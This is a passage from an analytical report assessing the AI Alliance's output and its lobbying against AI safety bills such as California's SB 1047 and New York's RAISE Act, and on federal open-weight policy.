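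Milestone One was scheduled to run from September to November 2026. It had three parts: training across more nodes with unequal hardware, closing the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and turning draft rules for data into a framework that partners can sign. On 30 November the project's page still had no results from the milestone and no base model, which was due by the end of the year. The planned model is small and would mainly show that the partners can complete the whole process together.

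### Output against the six launch objectives

The Alliance's work since 2023 covers its original objectives unevenly:

| Launch objective | Main output | How much is there to show? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and safety tools | GEO-Bench-2, DoomArena, CUBE | A good deal, with members' researchers doing much of the work |
| Open foundation models | SemiKong, Tapestry's first experiments | A specialised model, but no general base model yet |
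| Hardware software | Plans for Tapestry to run on different kinds of hardware | Very little |
| Skills and research | A 2024 guide to AI competencies, a partnership with the US national AI research resource pilot | Some, though its reach is unclear |
| Information for policymakers | A working definition of open-source AI, articles on policy | A steady supply |
| Open development initiatives | Tapestry, Gofannon, the Open Trusted Data Initiative | The most distinctive work by the Alliance itself |

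The Alliance has produced little on hardware and has no prominent project devoted to it. This is surprising, given how much the chipmakers among its founding members stood to gain. Tapestry may eventually produce some of the necessary software, since its partners own different machines and people from both AMD and Nvidia attended the Paris workshop. For now, though, Tapestry's infrastructure group is trying to make one training programme work, which is a much narrower task than helping developers everywhere use a wider range of chips.

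## How much has it influenced law and the AI industry?

Since 2024, the AI Alliance has opposed state bills on the safety of the largest AI models and urged federal agencies not to restrict open weights. It has often got roughly what it wanted. But larger and better-connected organisations wanted the same things, and it is hard to find a decision that clearly depended on the Alliance's arguments.

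### What California's SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May.

Legislators amended the bill several times. The June version, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. The computing threshold was about ten times the amount used to train the most advanced models of the time. The bill addressed "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure.

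Developers of these models would have had to:

- protect the model from misuse, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down, all before training it
- assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards before releasing it
- withhold it if there was still an unreasonable risk of such a harm
- certify their compliance every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours
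- obtain a certificate from an independent auditor, starting in 2028.

Legislators later dropped a planned state division that would have overseen developers, but they kept the annual audits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

### Would it have hurt open developers?

The Alliance publicly opposed the bill in May 2024 and later asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. In a short veto letter, it argued that the bill's "undue burdens" on open-source development would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more reliant on proprietary ones. The letter did not identify the provisions that would have these effects.

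The California Chamber of Commerce, another opponent, complained more specifically that the bill would require developers to build a "full shutdown" capability into their models and could make them liable for uses they had no control over. A developer can monitor a closed model's customers and cut them off, but cannot do that to people who have downloaded a model's weights. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, made a similar point in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), comparing the bill to telling people not to produce raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

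Supporters thought these fears were exaggerated. Wiener called SB-1047 "a light touch, basic safety bill" in Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024), and the Assembly committee's staff said its requirements were "not onerous". The committee's June amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so a company that published its weights would not have needed a way to switch off other people's copies.

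According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, the final version of the bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" and left most of the details of their safety protocols to them. Anyone who fine-tuned a large model would have become responsible for it only if they spent more than $10 million doing so.

These thresholds would have exempted almost all open developers from direct duties, but many of them build on models from the few companies that the bill might have covered. If Meta had stopped publishing Llama for fear of liability, a start-up that used it would have suffered even though the bill didn't apply to it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported Meta's argument that developers would publish less. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern was reasonable.

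The best evidence for the Alliance's side came from the committee's staff. Under the June version, a developer stayed responsible for its model until someone else fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. The staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI said that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour. Someone else could therefore alter a model with very little computing while its original developer remained responsible for it.

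But if strangers can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, that is also a reason to be careful about publishing it. The Alliance's letter did not address this.

### Did the Alliance help to defeat it?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He named none of the bill's opponents and did not mention open source.

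Newsom's second objection resembles IBM's argument for "precision regulation" of AI's uses, which the company was already promoting when the Alliance launched. But the California Chamber of Commerce had made the same objection in June. His first objection suggests a need to regulate more models, which the Alliance did not want.

Other opponents of the bill had far more influence over a California governor. Google and Meta wrote to lawmakers, more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the incubator Y Combinator, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, said it would harm the state's economy with little benefit to public safety. They also made the open-source argument that developers could not completely control what people did with their products.

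Roll Call attributed the defeat to this mixture of opponents, naming Google, Mozilla and the members of Congress but not the Alliance. In *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), Fortune described an "intense lobbying campaign" by the technology industry. Newsom may not have needed much persuading, since he had warned at an AI symposium in May, months before the Alliance asked him for a veto, that California could put itself "in a perilous position" by regulating too much.

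The Alliance contributed to the campaign against SB 1047. The industry group Chamber of Progress quoted its statement in a list of opponents, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The Alliance was missing from the Assembly committee's June list of registered opponents, but so were Google and Meta, so its absence is weak evidence about how active it was. It was probably one more member of a coalition that would have been powerful without it.

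The fight over SB 1047 divided the industry differently from how the Alliance's founders had predicted. At the launch, Yann LeCun and IBM's Chris Padilla had accused closed developers of seeking regulation that would hold back open rivals. Yet Google opposed the bill, and Anthropic offered its support only if legislators weakened it. Some Alliance members were also less critical of the bill than the Alliance's letter. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable was "definitely in line" with the company's past positions. He complained that its drafters had overlooked public bodies, philanthropic groups and coalitions of researchers that train models.

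### California's second attempt

After the veto, Newsom recruited AI experts to help the state develop a different approach. Their working group published a draft report in 2025, and the Alliance responded with *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The Alliance asked the group to justify the need for new regulation, since existing laws might be enough, and to present open-source AI as a way to address wider concerns about governing the technology.

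The Alliance also wanted the group to pay more attention to the businesses that deploy models. The same model can summarise a restaurant menu or a patient's symptoms, and the risks are different. The Alliance argued that developers should not have to "micromanage" such uses.

One of the Alliance's answers did not address the working group's question, which was where experts were struggling to reach a scientific consensus and how to bridge the gaps. The Alliance instead listed five open models for specialised fields, which was useful publicity for its members. IBM had developed three of the models, alone or with NASA.

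In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to the vetoed bill. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law also protects whistleblowers. Legislators left out the shutdown requirement that had most alarmed open developers, but still placed the main duties on the companies that build models.

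The Alliance got a lighter law than SB 1047, but not the shift towards deployers that it had requested. Legislators had good reason to write a lighter bill regardless of the Alliance, because Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a Meta spokesperson calling the law "a positive step".

### US federal agencies

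The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, produced the outcome closest to the Alliance's position. President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for a recommendation on open-weight models, and the NTIA asked the public for comments. The Alliance described its submission in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*.

In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of model weights "at this time". It recommended monitoring the risks and being ready to respond, which left open later restrictions. The AI Alliance welcomed the report and noted that its submission had also stressed the benefits of open models for science and society. But the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, had expressed a similar view earlier that month, saying that open-weight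 models could drive innovation and reduce costs.

The Alliance made a more detailed case to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was drafting guidance on how developers should prevent people from misusing powerful models. The AI Alliance objected to three features of the first draft:

1. NIST focused on a model's original developer, although the companies that adapt and deploy the model can often deal with risks better.
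2. It recommended that developers be able to monitor a model's use, moderate its behaviour and withdraw access after release. Developers cannot do this once others have the weights.
3. It did not consistently use "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is low.

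The Alliance also thought NIST was asking developers to follow safety protocols that did not exist yet, and recommended research to create them. It cited the Frontier Model Forum's advice on marginal risk to support its case, so the two bodies agreed on at least this point.

NIST's second draft, published in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk and added guidance for open models and for other companies in the supply chain. These changes closely match the Alliance's requests. Other commenters had raised similar points, so the Alliance cannot claim the changes as its own, but its influence is more plausible here than in the SB 1047 veto because NIST was asking for technical comments and the Alliance supplied specific ones. The guidance is voluntary, so even clear influence would have had limited legal effect.

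### New York and the EU

The Alliance had less success in New York, where its trade association wrote to legislative leaders in 2025 to oppose the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Alliance said the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not control and would effectively stop them from releasing frontier open-source models in the state. It also said that choosing which models to regulate by the amount of computing used to train them was outdated.

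The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. This was a defeat for the Alliance, which had asked for the bill to fail, although the changes may have made the law easier for its members to accept.

The Alliance favors an exemption in the EU's AI Act and cited it in comments to California, but the Alliance can hardly take credit for it. European negotiators were already debating the exemption when the Alliance launched, and they reached a political agreement on the Act later that week. Individual members could have lobbied for the exemption earlier, but that would have been their own work.

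### The lobbying plan for 2026 and 2027

The Association now plans to do much more of this work. On its membership page, *A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry*, it tells companies that regulation could block open-source models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded", without saying who the other side is.

Its plan for 2026 and 2027 has four parts. It wants to:

- run a public campaign with press coverage, expert voices and statements that people can sign
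- publish explanations of the main policy issues
- brief Congress, the administration and federal agencies
- write a policy framework for AI, modelled on the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce.

The last of these reveals the most about what the Association wants. The Clinton administration published the original framework in 1997, arguing that the private sector should lead in developing internet commerce and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on it. A modern equivalent would presumably favour light regulation of AI in general, which would benefit closed developers too. That could win the Association more allies, but its contribution would be even harder to distinguish from the rest of the industry's lobbying.

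The Association says it is still "scaling" its policy effort. The Alliance's record so far is mostly letters and written comments, and a sustained campaign in Washington might achieve more. Such a campaign would be easier to judge if the Association asked for specific changes to individual bills, as the Alliance did with NIST's guidance.

### Competition from other coalitions

The Alliance is no longer the obvious place for companies to cooperate on open AI. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a founding member of the Alliance, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to look after open standards and software for AI agents. One of the new foundation's first projects was the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

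The Alliance's Gofannon project addresses part of the same problem by letting developers use one tool in several agent frameworks. But Anthropic, which develops closed models, had released the protocol in November 2024, five months before the Alliance introduced Gofannon, and the protocol became far more prominent. The new foundation therefore did not take this work away from the Alliance.

In July 2026 Nvidia led the creation of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition that IBM joined. Nvidia had stayed out of IBM and Meta's AI Alliance in 2023, when analysts at New Street Research thought it was partly aimed at Nvidia. IBM can belong to both groups without giving up on its own, but it no longer needs the AI Alliance to work with Nvidia on open AI.

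### Who makes the strongest open-weight models?

The AI Alliance promised at its launch to increase the supply of open foundation models. By December 2026 many were available, but the best came from China, where Moonshot AI makes the Kimi series.

Moonshot and Meta both publish strong models, but only Meta was a founding member of the Alliance. Companies have their own commercial reasons to publish weights, and there is no sign that Moonshot did so because of the Alliance.

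Regulation does not explain China's lead very well either. Ion Stoica, whose company Anyscale was a founding member, predicted in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American models within a year. According to The Markup, three of the six best open models were already Chinese by a ranking method he had helped devise. Newsom vetoed the bill, and a Chinese company took the lead anyway, though SB 1047 might have widened the gap.
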